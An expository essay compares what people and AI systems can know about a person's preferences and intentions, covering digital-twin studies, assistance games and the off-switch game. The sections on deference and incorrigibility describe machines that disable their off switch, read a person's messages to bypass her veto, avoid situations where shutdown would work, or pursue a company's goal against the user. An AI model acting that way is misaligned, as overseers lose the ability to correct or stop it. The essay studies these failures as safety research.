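Other people judge some things about a person better than the person does. For *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire had 165 people rate their own personalities, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. She then compared the ratings with the participants' behaviour in tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, which are hard to see from outside, while friends were better at judging intelligence and related traits, where people have a motive to flatter themselves. Participants, friends and strangers judged extraversion about equally well.

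Most preferences are probably like anxiety in this respect, because others can't easily see them. A preference that reflects on someone's character may be more like intelligence. A friend might know better than the person does how much they really want to help a neighbour move house.

In 2015, long before people could talk to an AI for hours about their lives, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used a computer to predict people's personality scores from their Facebook likes. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own questionnaire answers, compared with 0.49 for judgments by friends and family. (A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement about who scores higher, and 0 none.) The study could not show that the computer judged people's personalities more accurately than they did themselves, because their own answers were the standard of accuracy. But the computer's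 judgments predicted some outcomes, including substance use, better than people's own scores did.

### Digital twins

In 2014 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that Google would know people better than their partners did, and perhaps better than people knew themselves. *Better than they know themselves* (2025) collects this and similar claims. The closest thing to a test of these claims so far involves digital twins, AI models that use a person's data to answer new questions as that person would.

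Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions, and filled in surveys. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, then tried to predict their answers to General Social Survey questions without seeing the answers it had to predict.

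When Park and colleagues' participants repeated the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers 79.5% of the time. Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by this figure, so that a twin scores 100% if it matches the person's answers as often as the person matches their own earlier ones. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% accuracy in the first version of the study was such a ratio. The last column below gives the ratio for the revised results.

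| How the answer was predicted | Agreement with the person's first answer | Share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers, with the interview and surveys | 75.2% | 95% |
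| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The ratio flatters weak predictors. Someone who always picked the most common answer would score 75% without knowing anything about anyone in particular.

Scores can also exceed 100%. Suppose a person answers yes to a question on 80% of days and no on the rest, regardless of what they said before. Their answers on two different days will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A machine that always predicted yes would be right 80% of the time, and would score 118% (80 ÷ 68). But the person could make the same prediction. The two-week figure measures how consistent people's answers are, and people might do better if they tried to predict their own answers.

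Most of the twins' improvement came from having more information about each person. The smaller model in the table reached only 62.2% when it had demographic facts but no interview or surveys. Inference also mattered. The same model reached 69.0% when it had all the information about the person but no training on other participants' answers. The interviews stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave the model evidence from which to infer the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

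But the interviews did not help the twins predict what people would do in games with real money at stake, such as choosing how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most information were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and when people made the same choices again, they were off by 0.21. The twins' choices were closer to a textbook profit-maximizer's than people's were.

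Digital twins have also done badly on unfamiliar questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with the same people, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's on the response scale. The twins scored 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for a model given only demographic facts, 73.4% for one given no information about the person, and 62.9% for random answers.

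Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins' answers reflected differences between people, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Suppose two people of similar background rate how little control they feel they have, and answer 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while their twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the twins' predictions correctly show who feels less in control. Correlation measures this difference. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and people's own was 0.20, compared with about 0.15 using demographic facts alone.

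The studies used different kinds of questions, which may explain much of the gap between their results. Park and colleagues' survey covered politics, religion and family, on which many people have settled views that come out in a long interview. Peng and colleagues often asked for reactions to things their participants had never seen. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, but Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got the average correlation above about 0.23.

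Other studies have found the same weakness. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed twelve behavioural studies and found that twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which people differed from the average. They point out that shuffling the predictions among participants would leave the average unchanged. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tried to predict people's answers to personality questionnaires. The models often stayed close to a typical person's answers, and the clearest exceptions came from GPT-4.

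Part of the trouble may lie in how companies train these models. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, made models worse at matching human behaviour on a benchmark called Psych-201.

On familiar survey questions, people are still a few points ahead of their AI twins, and much of that lead comes from information they can share by talking. More talking may not close the rest of the gap. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a fifth of the interview provided most of the benefit. On new questions, it is harder to tell whether the twins lack facts or draw too little from the ones they have. People don't need to infer their own answer, because they can look at the new thing and see how they react.

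### What a person would want on reflection

Nobody can check a prediction of what someone would want after ideal reflection, because the ideal reflection never takes place. Ordinary reflection is an uncertain guide to what that person would want. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let people choose a poster to take home. Those who first thought about their reasons chose a different kind of poster from the others and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. They had apparently given too much weight to the reasons that were easiest to put into words. Thinking about a poster for a few minutes is very different from reflecting carefully on a career, but the result suggests that a considered preference is not always the truer one.

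Some choices also change what a person wants. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* considers someone who is deciding whether to have a child and tries to imagine what being a parent will feel like. An AI could infer this better than the person can, since it can draw on what many parents have written, much as Gilbert would advise. But the person may want different things before and after having a child, and better forecasts of both sets of preferences would not settle which should guide the decision.

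Neither the person nor the AI clearly knows better in this last sense. The AI may be better at working out the consequences of each choice, but the person knows more about which considerations move them. The person may also be entitled to decide what counts as a good reason, though that is a question of authority more than of knowledge.

An AI that helps someone reflect on what they want may also change what they want. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which people talked to AI versions of their future selves. The conversations shifted their preferences and led them to take more possibilities seriously, and meeting only one future self could subtly steer the decision. If the AI then correctly predicts what the person wants, that may be partly because it influenced their preference.

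## Why an AI uncertain about preferences would consult people, and when it would stop

The resident's agent could ask her whether she prefers the river road. But asking takes time and she may answer badly, so the agent has to judge whether asking is worthwhile. Computer scientists have modelled this decision as a game in which the goal is the person's private information.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what they do and on a number, θ, that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each value θ might have, and learns more about θ by watching the human. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

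The robot aims to do well by the human's standards. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that this person wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself. Because the two share a reward, both gain when the human teaches the robot.

In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to a human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she very slightly prefers paperclips. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But if she did that with the robot watching, it would probably conclude that she much preferred paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that she hardly minds which she gets and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2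 more than the 90 paperclips.

### What a machine gains by asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler game to study when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

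A human who knows U and never errs will allow the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. Without her, the robot has to make the same choice whether U is positive or negative, and the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worse:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is never less than E[U] or 0. If U might be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. The gain from waiting is the expected harm that her veto prevents if the robot would otherwise have acted, and the expected benefit that her approval makes possible if it would otherwise have switched itself off.

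Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −8 otherwise. Acting at once yields

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

on average, while asking yields

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 3.2 by asking. As with the closed bridge, she can predict the error in its estimate of 2.8, which is 7.2 too low if the action is good and 10.8 too high if it is bad. The robot asks because it knows she can predict this error.

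The robot must therefore treat her decision as evidence about U. If it thought the switch went off at random, as when lightning cuts the power, waiting would only risk losing a good action, so the robot would do better to disable the switch.

### People who make mistakes

If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, she will sometimes veto a good action and sometimes allow a bad one. Asking her is then worth

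0.9 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 8 = 5.08

This is still much better than 2.8. But her advice loses its value as the robot becomes surer that the action is good.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Asking someone who never errs | Asking someone who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.80 | 6.00 | 5.08 |
| 80% | 6.40 | 8.00 | 7.04 |
| 90% | 8.20 | 9.00 | 8.02 |
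| 99% | 9.82 | 9.90 | 8.90 |

The robot stops asking her once it is about 88% confident that an action is good. Beyond that point, it would lose more from the good actions she vetoed by mistake than it would gain from the bad ones she caught. At 99% confidence, it would consult only someone who erred less than 0.8% of the time. Even a perfect adviser would then raise its expected payoff by only 0.08, which any inconvenience in asking could outweigh.

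However, in one case in a hundred, the robot expects 9.82 from an action that is actually worth −8. The person could predict this error of almost 18 points, which is larger than any she could have predicted when the robot was unsure. The robot no longer asks for her private information, even though it is most valuable in these cases.

Her flat error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when little is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to ask about important decisions. They also accept that a machine should sometimes ignore people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

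A designer could keep the robot asking by making it less sure than its evidence warrants, but it would then make worse decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot helped its user most when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders and uses them to infer what its owner wants. If the owner always gives the best order, the robot should always obey. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model of her can do better than one that follows every order. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

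### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky and others see this as a general weakness of the approach, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers to people because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can from them. It may also resist them before then, because it can foresee that it will know more later.

In the example above, waiting for the fallible person is worth 5.08. If the robot could instead disable its switch, learn what she wants in some other way, such as by reading her messages, and then act only if the action is good, that would be worth 6. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's use of the switch, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that other sources of information could give it a reason to disable the switch first.

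If the machine has learned a person's preferences correctly, she has lost her informational advantage over it, much as the resident does when she reports the closed bridge. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, concedes that this may be acceptable. The danger is that the machine finishes learning with a mistaken view of what she wants.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that considers only three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It is uncertain which is right, so it asks people for their favourite colour. They say red, and it covers the universe in red paperclips. People never wanted any of the three, but the AI couldn't learn this from their answers because it only used them to choose among its three theories.

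The same post reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the computer scientists who developed assistance games. Russell replied that the paperclip AI could go wrong only because its designers had given the truth a probability of zero. An AI that started with weak assumptions would converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission while it was unsure. He added that if its final goal was slightly wrong and people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without its help.

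Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking people when it no longer expects to learn anything worth the effort of asking, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the theories it has not ruled out. He expects any learning rule that anyone now knows how to write down to produce an average disastrously far from what people want.

The dispute is largely about whether a machine can make an error that no further evidence would correct. Simple models show that it can. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeyed too little when its model left out something its owner cared about, and too much when the model included things she didn't care about. They therefore recommend that a robot's model include too much rather than too little. Early studies of assistance games typically allowed for ten or fewer possible goals, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised the number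 to about 10⁴⁰⁰. This makes it less likely that the true goal is missing, but the list still contains only the kinds of goals its designers thought to describe.

A machine can also misunderstand someone whose true goal is among those it considers. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) consider a human and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. For the shape the human wants, her next block must go at the side, so she puts it there. For the other shape, the block could equally well go at the side or on top. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it will therefore judge her move twice as likely if she wants the first shape. If it began 70% confident in the other shape, it is still 54% confident, and it finishes the wrong one. Putting the block on top would have made it more confident in the wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts more than two-thirds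 confident in the wrong shape, no move of hers can correct it in time.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes the person chooses her moves partly to make her goal clear. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, where its meaning was clear, so the robot can rule that shape out when she puts the block at the side. The method gives an exact solution only for games in which one move can identify the goal. The robot could also infer the wrong goal if someone who wanted the other shape put a block at the side without thinking.

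A machine has a reason to keep asking people what they want if their preferences change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers a case in which the human sees her own preferences change, the assistant sees only her actions, and the two start with no common language.

Most of this work also assumes a single person with no reason to mislead. When several people want different things, some may exaggerate their preferences to influence the robot, as the resident on the bridge road might do in her traffic reports. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) examines how far people can be kept honest by making them give something up to demonstrate a preference they don't have.

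### Preferences that behaviour can't reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine could learn to predict everything a person does by watching her and still be entirely wrong about what she wants.

They describe a person as a set of preferences combined with a planner, which turns those preferences into actions and includes any biases. Suppose the resident always drives along the river. She may like the river road and choose well, she may hate it and reliably choose the road she likes least, or she may have no preference and drive that way regardless. All three descriptions fit everything she does, and for any preferences at all, some planner would produce the same behaviour.

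Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. But the description in which she likes the river and chooses well is about as simple as the one in which she hates it and chooses badly, because reversing both her preferences and her planner turns one into the other. Some of the simplest descriptions are also useless, such as the one in which everything she does is exactly what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that any description people would find reasonable is more complicated, because it has to specify when people make mistakes and how large those mistakes are.

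The proof applies to human observers too, so it does not show that people have a permanent advantage over machines. People often agree about when someone is acting against their own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. People did not get these assumptions from observation alone. Designers could give an AI the same assumptions. The AI could also learn from human writing to predict which choices people call irrational, though it would still have to assume that these judgments are a good guide to what people want.

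The resident may have evidence that no observer has, because she can feel whether she is enjoying the drive. If she tells the machine, her words are one more piece of behaviour, and it has to assume that she is usually honest and usually right. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that her account would settle the matter, since people's statements about their values can change with the order of the questions, and people overlook their own biases. But an unreliable report can still be useful, as her reports about the bridge were. The theorem shows only that machines and people both need assumptions to infer preferences from behaviour, so any advantage she has comes from access to her own feelings.

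Those assumptions don't have to be exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from three standard models before a machine using those models draws false conclusions about the person's preferences. They note that real human behaviour is much more complex than any of the three.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the deeper possibility that people have no single scale of value for a machine to discover. There may be no fact about how many minutes of delay the view of the river is worth to the resident. If so, neither she nor the agent can be right about the number, and she can't predict the error in an estimate of it, though she might still know that she doesn't want to go over the bridge today.

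### When both sides have private information

Even a robot that knew exactly what a person wanted might need to be stopped, because the person might know a crucial fact that the robot doesn't, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote. The robot might also know something that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to cover both possibilities.

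In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code made for version 1 | Code made for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
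| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, she should say yes only on version 2, and the average result is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If it instead runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The assistant does best by sometimes acting without asking her, even though she never makes mistakes and they want the same thing. When it does ask, she can infer that the code is for version 2.

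They would do better still if she told the assistant which version she had. It could then run the code only when the two matched, for an average of 2. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) similarly argues that, in machine prediction, getting the missing fact from an expert and combining it with the machine's own data can be more accurate than handing the expert the whole decision.

Garber and colleagues proved more generally that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other side can make the decision alone without any loss. So a person who can share all her private information doesn't need the final say, as long as the machine shares her goal. By the same result, the machine could instead tell her everything and leave the decision to her.

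Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example, she at first knows only whether her system is version 2 or some form of version 1, and the assistant always asks. When she learns the exact version, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking and to ask only about the other. She then knows from being asked which type of code she is deciding about, so she can make better use of what she has learned. These results assume that there is a single decision, that the person is rational and that asking itself has no downside.

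Some researchers would therefore not rely on the machine's uncertainty. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines deference to include deferring to people on decisions where an AI believes it knows better than they do what is right or what they will later prefer. It also warns that too much deference could cause catastrophic errors. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate goal that takes priority over the machine's task, and proves that such a machine would accept correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game.

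### Machines that know and do not care

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example of a machine that learns a person's private information and still acts against her interests. An action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, where θ is either 0 or 1 and only she knows which. A programmer has mistakenly given the machine the formula 2 + 52θ. If θ is 1, the action is worth −50 to her, but once the machine learns θ, it expects the action to be worth 54. She can predict that its estimate will be 104 points too high even after she tells it everything she knows, and if she orders it to shut down, it has no reason to obey.

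Carey's faulty machine would obey a hard-wired shutdown command but, if it could, it would avoid situations in which the command worked.

If the machine's 54 is its estimate of what the action is worth to her, it is wrong about what she wants, and she can use her private knowledge to predict the error. A machine could also have the right estimate and not act on it. Suppose the company that runs the resident's navigation agent earns a toll each time she crosses the bridge. The agent might predict precisely how much more she would enjoy the river road and send her over the bridge anyway. She could foresee that she won't like the route, but the agent's estimate would contain no error for her to find, so telling it her preferences again would not help.

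A machine with such a goal may have good reason to study her preferences. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, an online forum post, points out that even a permanently misaligned agent would try to learn what people want, because this would be useful to it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote in 2016 that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, because designers who could specify the right reward could program a machine to pursue it. Yudkowsky disputed that they could program this, arguing in his exchange with Russell that nobody knows how to make a system trained by deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, pursue a chosen goal in the outside world. Russell thought future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program.

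The resident can't tell from one bad route whether her agent has misjudged her or is serving someone else. If she states her preference and the route changes, the agent had probably misjudged her. If the route stays the same, the agent may not believe her, may have a fault like the one in Carey's example, or may not care. She could learn more by asking it to predict how she would rate each road, provided it has no reason to lie. If it correctly predicts that she prefers the river road and still sends her over the bridge, it probably has some other goal.

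## Whether people can predict their own actions from their intentions

On Friday evening the resident decides to visit her sister the next morning, and tells nobody. Her navigation agent has a record of every trip she has made for years, but not of this decision. She seems even better placed than the finance director with the quarter's figures, because the director only learned the figures, while the resident decides whether the visit happens.

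### Deciding and predicting

People usually know what they are doing without watching themselves do it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), called this non-observational knowledge. Someone can know that they have moved their arm without looking, and if a noise makes them jump, they can usually say what made them jump. When their leg jerks as they are falling asleep, they know that it moved, but they don't know why in the same direct way. People know their actions in this way only under some descriptions. A woman driving to her sister's knows that she is doing that, but may not know that she is holding up an ambulance.

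Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia article also called *Intention*, describes Anscombe's example of a detective who follows a shopper and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match his basket, he changes what is in the basket, whereas the detective would correct his list. The navigation agent is in the detective's position, so when the resident misses the turning to her sister's, it has to revise its prediction, while she turns the car round.

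*Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* (Newstead, 2009) defends Anscombe against other philosophers who have accused her of confusion. One reason to doubt her account is that a person's action can fail in ways she notices only by looking. For example, she may think she is locking a door when the key hasn't turned.

Hampshire and Hart (1958), in *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, applied a similar idea to the future. On their view, a person who has decided what to do is certain of it because of her reasons for doing it, and needs no evidence that it will happen. If she instead worked out from her past behaviour exactly what she was going to do, she would be treating the action as something she could not decide. Hieronymi (2026) gives the example of a player who expects to lose a match. She may have predicted the loss from evidence, such as her opponent's record, or she may have decided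 to throw the match for a reason, such as a bribe.

The resident had no inside information about Saturday until Friday evening. In *Uncertainty and Control*, Hansson (2017) distinguishes uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to not having decided yet. The resident could not have learned what she was going to choose by reading her own travel records, but the agent could have used them to make a fair guess.

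Once she has decided, she knows what she intends. She can still be wrong about what she will do.

### How often people do what they intend

In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier reviews, covering 422 studies that asked people what they intended to do and later checked what they did. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour. The studies covered 82,107 people, and intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour (Prestwich and colleagues, 2015).

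A made-up example with the same correlation shows how useful an intention is for forecasting. The resident visits her sister on 30% of Saturdays. On 40% of Fridays she intends to go the next day, and she then goes 60% of the time. In the other weeks she goes 10% of the time. An agent that doesn't know her plans and always predicts 30% is 30 percentage points too low when she intends to go and 20 points too high when she doesn't. The table scores three ways of forecasting her visits by average squared error, counting a visit as 1 and no visit as 0.

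| Forecast of a visit | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 30% every week | 0.21 |
| 100% when she intends to go, 0% when she doesn't | 0.22 |
| 60% when she intends to go, 10% when she doesn't | 0.15 |

If the resident is sure she will do whatever she intends, her forecasts are slightly worse than the agent's, even though only she knows her plans. To beat the agent, she also has to know how often she keeps such plans. The agent could make this better forecast too if she told it her plans each Friday, because it could count how often she carried them out.

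Past behaviour already gives some of the information that an intention would. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, pooled six reviews and found an average correlation of 0.42 between intention and behaviour across 465 studies. In the 239 studies that controlled for past behaviour, it fell to 0.22. The lower figure is more relevant to an AI with years of records, but it may be too low because researchers usually measure past and future behaviour in the same way, which can make past behaviour look like a better guide than it is.

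Many of these correlations come from comparing different people, a limitation that the sports scientist Darko Jekauc stresses in a recent review. People who intend to exercise do more of it than people who don't, but this is only indirect evidence that a given person exercises more in the weeks when she intends to.

A new intention should give the resident the largest advantage, since her records can't reflect a plan she has only just made. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviewed 47 experiments that strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. Compared with the other group, intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. New intentions therefore seem to change what people do, but less than one might expect. Some of the change in behaviour probably had other causes, because behaviour still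 changed by 0.20 standard deviations in 15 more experiments that hardly changed intentions.

Most of the gap between intention and action comes from people who intend to act and then don't. Few people do things they didn't intend to do, so the resident can predict her actions more confidently for weeks when she doesn't plan to visit.

Some people forget their intentions. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young people forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% forgot when something else took up part of their attention. Others change their minds. Conner and Norman report a study in which intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable over time, and at 0.27 among those whose intentions were less stable.

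Habits can also override intentions. The resident might set off for her sister's on Saturday and find herself on the road to work. An agent that relied on her weekday trips could have predicted this better than she did.

### Whether other people predict better

People are especially optimistic about how soon they will finish things. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who had nearly finished their theses when they would hand them in. On average, the 33 whose theses arrived during the study had predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. The other four still hadn't finished two semesters later. The students had also said how long they would need if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and about half took even longer.

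The students' forecasts were still informative, with a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so the students who expected to take longest mostly did. Someone who knew that the students were generally optimistic could have used the forecasts to rank them and then added time to each forecast. But adding time does not always make a forecast more accurate. The students' worst-case dates were less optimistic on average than their best guesses, yet missed by just as many days, because more of them were later than the actual finish.

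Buehler and colleagues asked other students to say aloud or write down what they were thinking as they made predictions. The students mostly imagined how the work would go and hardly ever mentioned earlier projects that had run late. Even a simple AI could notice the pattern if it had a record of those projects.

In a later experiment, 41 students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment, and 123 observers each predicted the date for one of them. The students expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers expected 8.5, so they erred in the other direction, and they were no more accurate overall. They had also seen the students' forecasts, so their predictions depended partly on the students' inside information.

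Outsiders have a clearer advantage when people want to think well of themselves. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked students whether they would buy a daffodil at a charity sale. As Dunning (2013) reports in *The paradox of knowing*, 83% said they would, but they expected only 56% of their peers to, and 43% actually bought one. In another study, 90% of the eligible students in a class said they would vote in a presidential election. Other students, who knew a few facts about each of them, such as their interest in the election, predicted that 67% would vote, and 61% did.

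These averages don't show that the outsiders knew better which students would vote. In one of the voting studies, students and peers who knew five facts about them could tell voters from non-voters about equally well. The students' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.51 with what they did, compared with 0.48 for the peers' predictions. Everything else the students knew about themselves apparently helped them very little.

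People who know someone well can predict even more accurately. Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross asked 74 students, and their parents and roommates, about the students' romantic relationships. They checked which couples were still together six months later, and again a year after that. The students were the most optimistic and the least accurate, according to the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists Explore Why Relationships Last* (1997). Parents were more accurate, and roommates were the most accurate. The study only partly tests whether people know their own intentions, because a student who intends to stay can't stop their partner from leaving.

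Nobody is very good at predicting what a particular person will do. Gordon, Thorson and colleagues conclude in *Toward a Science of Relationship Forecasting* that it is still hard to predict what will happen to a particular couple, even after decades of research on what makes relationships last. AI has also had trouble predicting individual choices, including those in games for real money that Park and colleagues tested with digital twins. But those twins were built from interviews and surveys, and a system with years of data on what someone does might do much better.

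People who opened Manifold markets on their own goals may have bet well because they knew their plans better than other traders did. They could also make a prediction come true by working harder at the goal after betting on it, which a roommate betting on the same goal couldn't do.

### Doing the opposite of the forecast

Suppose the resident resolves to do the opposite of whatever the agent announces. If it announces that she will take the river road, she takes the bridge instead. Even if the agent knows about her resolution, it has no correct forecast to give her.

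Announcing a probability won't help the agent if she takes the bridge whenever the agent puts the chance of her taking the river road above 50%, and takes the river road otherwise. Any figure above 50% is too high, because she will then take the bridge, and any figure of 50% or less is too low, because she will then take the river road. So she can always predict the direction of the agent's error. By Yudkowsky's definition, no agent that had to announce its estimate could be epistemically efficient relative to her on this question, however intelligent and well informed it was. It could still correctly tell her that she will do the opposite of whatever it predicts.

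A forecast can be correct even when people react to it, if they don't react too sharply. Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so that the candidate's share of the vote will be 72% minus a fifth of whatever share a pollster announces. A pollster who announces 60% will be right. The social scientist Herbert Simon showed that such forecasts are possible. Scriven (1965) replied in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that there may be no correct forecast if enough voters switch sides as soon as the announced share passes 50%.

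Scriven thought that a person could be unpredictable, even if nobody announced anything, if she cared more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she got. Say the river road is worth 5 to the resident and the bridge 3, and she gets another 4 for proving the agent wrong. She then does better by going against the prediction, whichever it is. If the agent expects her to take the river road, she gets 5 by taking it and 7 by taking the bridge. If it expects her to take the bridge, she gets 3 by taking it and 9 by taking the river road.

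His argument then runs as follows:

1. The resident knows all the information the agent is using, and can work out what it implies before she has to choose.
2. Suppose the information implies that she will take the river road.
3. She works this out, so she knows what the agent predicts even though nobody has told her.
4. She takes the bridge, and the prediction is false.
5. The same would happen if the information implied that she would take the bridge.

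The information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction, and if all of it is true, it implies no prediction. As Scriven noted, keeping the prediction secret would not help, because it could not be made in the first place.

He did not think this made her choice uncaused, and someone might explain it perfectly well afterwards. He also did not think more knowledge would help the agent, as long as she had the same knowledge and could allow for it.

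It wouldn't help the agent to work out its prediction and then reverse it, because the resident would copy the reversal too, as David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). However many times the agent reverses its prediction, she does the opposite of its final one.

Lewis and Richardson objected instead to Scriven's assumption that the agent and the resident would both have time to finish their calculations. To predict the resident, the agent has to calculate what she will do, which depends on her calculations about the agent. To find out the agent's prediction, she has to repeat its calculations, including the ones about her.

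Suppose that to predict the other, each needs one more minute than the other has. If she has ten minutes, an agent with eleven can predict her. She would need twelve to discover its prediction, so she can't deliberately go against it. If she has twelve, the agent would need thirteen, and with only eleven it has to guess. Either can predict the other if given enough time, but they can't both succeed, because each would need more time than the other.

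Scriven's proof requires both the resident and the agent to finish their calculations. If the resident runs out of time, she can't be sure of doing the opposite of what the agent predicts. If the agent runs out, its failure shows only that it should have had more time. Giving the resident unlimited time doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could have unlimited time too, and they might both calculate forever.

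Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that a predictor and a contrary person could both finish their calculations, though they did not prove it impossible. They took the oddness of Scriven's conclusion as a reason to doubt it. In practice, the resident would be at a large disadvantage because a capable AI can calculate far more than she can and may have data she has never seen. Scriven accepted that a prediction might succeed if she was wrong about what the predictor knew.

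Her resolution to do the opposite of what the agent announces may even make her easier to predict in secret, because an agent that knows her rule can use it to choose her route. The agent can write "river road" in a private file and tell her that she will take the bridge. She then takes the river road, and the private forecast is right.

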